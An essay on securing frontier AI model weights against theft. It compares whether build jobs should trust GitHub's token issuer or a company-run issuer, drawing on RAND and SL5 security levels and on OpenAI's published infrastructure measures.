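An issuer on the internet isn't enough to protect against OC5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Under the draft, model development takes place on a network with no outside connections, only tested and signed code can run on the systems that hold the weights, and two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights.

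A job on GitHub's machines couldn't reach such a network, so a stolen GitHub key would be useless there. The company would need an internal way to identify programs. It would also have to protect the key that signs approved code, because anyone who stole it might get a malicious program accepted. The draft is a first version from a task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

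Source code needs its own protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five tiers to research knowledge, which can be in code, documents and people's heads. If a company keeps its training methods in a GitHub repository, an intruder at GitHub could still read them, even if the company's own issuer protects the weights.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* says that the company's research systems run on Azure and Kubernetes, with identity built on Microsoft Entra. If access to those systems depends on Entra's tokens, it depends on Microsoft's signing keys, even if OpenAI runs its own issuer for builds.

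Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI also restricts access to its build pipelines, requires several people to approve infrastructure changes, and uses an in-house system called AccessManager to give staff limited, temporary permissions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

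These are sensible measures, but the published outline doesn't identify the issuer that OpenAI's build jobs use or explain how OpenAI protects the signing key. Another developer can't use the outline to choose between a shared issuer and its own. OpenAI and Anthropic explain in more detail how their APIs accept customers' tokens, but those explanations reveal little about the companies' own builds. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at both companies, but it sets out what a developer should do and doesn't report what either company does.

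### Four arrangements compared

The hypothetical developer has 120 AWS roles, three of them protected by a network condition. The table shows how many of these roles a thief could assume directly with each signing key.

| Arrangement | Stolen GitHub key opens | Stolen company key opens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared issuer for everything | 117 roles, 5 of which read weights | No such key |
| Shared issuer, but no build job can read weights | 117 roles, none of which reads weights | No such key |
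| Own issuer only for roles that read weights | 112 roles, none of which reads weights | 5 roles, all of which read weights |
| Own issuer for everything | None | 117 roles, 5 of which read weights |

Adding the network condition to the five exposed weight-reading roles would stop an attacker with either key from assuming them directly, though the indirect routes would remain. If the company runs its own issuer, it also has to make sure that none of the 112 roles that still trust GitHub can change the issuer's server, key policy or published key set.

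The right choice depends on which attackers want the weights. In the next table, "start-up" means a company that mainly expects OC1 and OC2 attackers, and "frontier developer" means one that expects OC3 and OC4. A small company with a very capable model counts as a frontier developer.

| Arrangement | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared issuer for everything | Acceptable only while losing the weights would do little harm | Unacceptable |
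| Shared issuer, but no build job can read weights | Best choice | Best starting point |
| Own issuer only for roles that read weights | Only if a job must read weights and can't use the cloud's machine identity | Worthwhile for jobs that can't do without the weights |
| Own issuer for everything | Too much to run and protect | Worthwhile only if source code and job control also leave GitHub |

Keeping build jobs away from the weights is the best starting point because it doesn't require guessing whether GitHub or the AI developer is more likely to lose a signing key. The developer must instead protect the release service that handles the weights, but it doesn't need to run an issuer for that service if the service runs on a cloud machine with its own role.

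A frontier developer may still have jobs that must read the weights, such as tests on its own GPU servers. If it runs its own issuer for those jobs, the issuer should keep its key in an HSM, run in an account with a separate administrator login, and serve only programs whose source code the developer has checked outside GitHub. Until the developer can do all this, it should run the tests by hand or on machines with a cloud identity.

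If an AI developer uses its own issuer for everything, a single signing key becomes as powerful inside the company as GitHub's was, and an issuer outage stops every deployment that needs cloud access. The developer would also still rely on other issuers, because PyPI accepts only those it supports and many outside packages would still come from projects that publish through GitHub.

If GitHub gave each enterprise a separate signing key, kept those keys in hardware security modules and let customers see every token signed for them, a frontier AI developer would gain much less protection from running its own issuer. Such a developer is a valuable customer and can ask for all three when it renews its contract.
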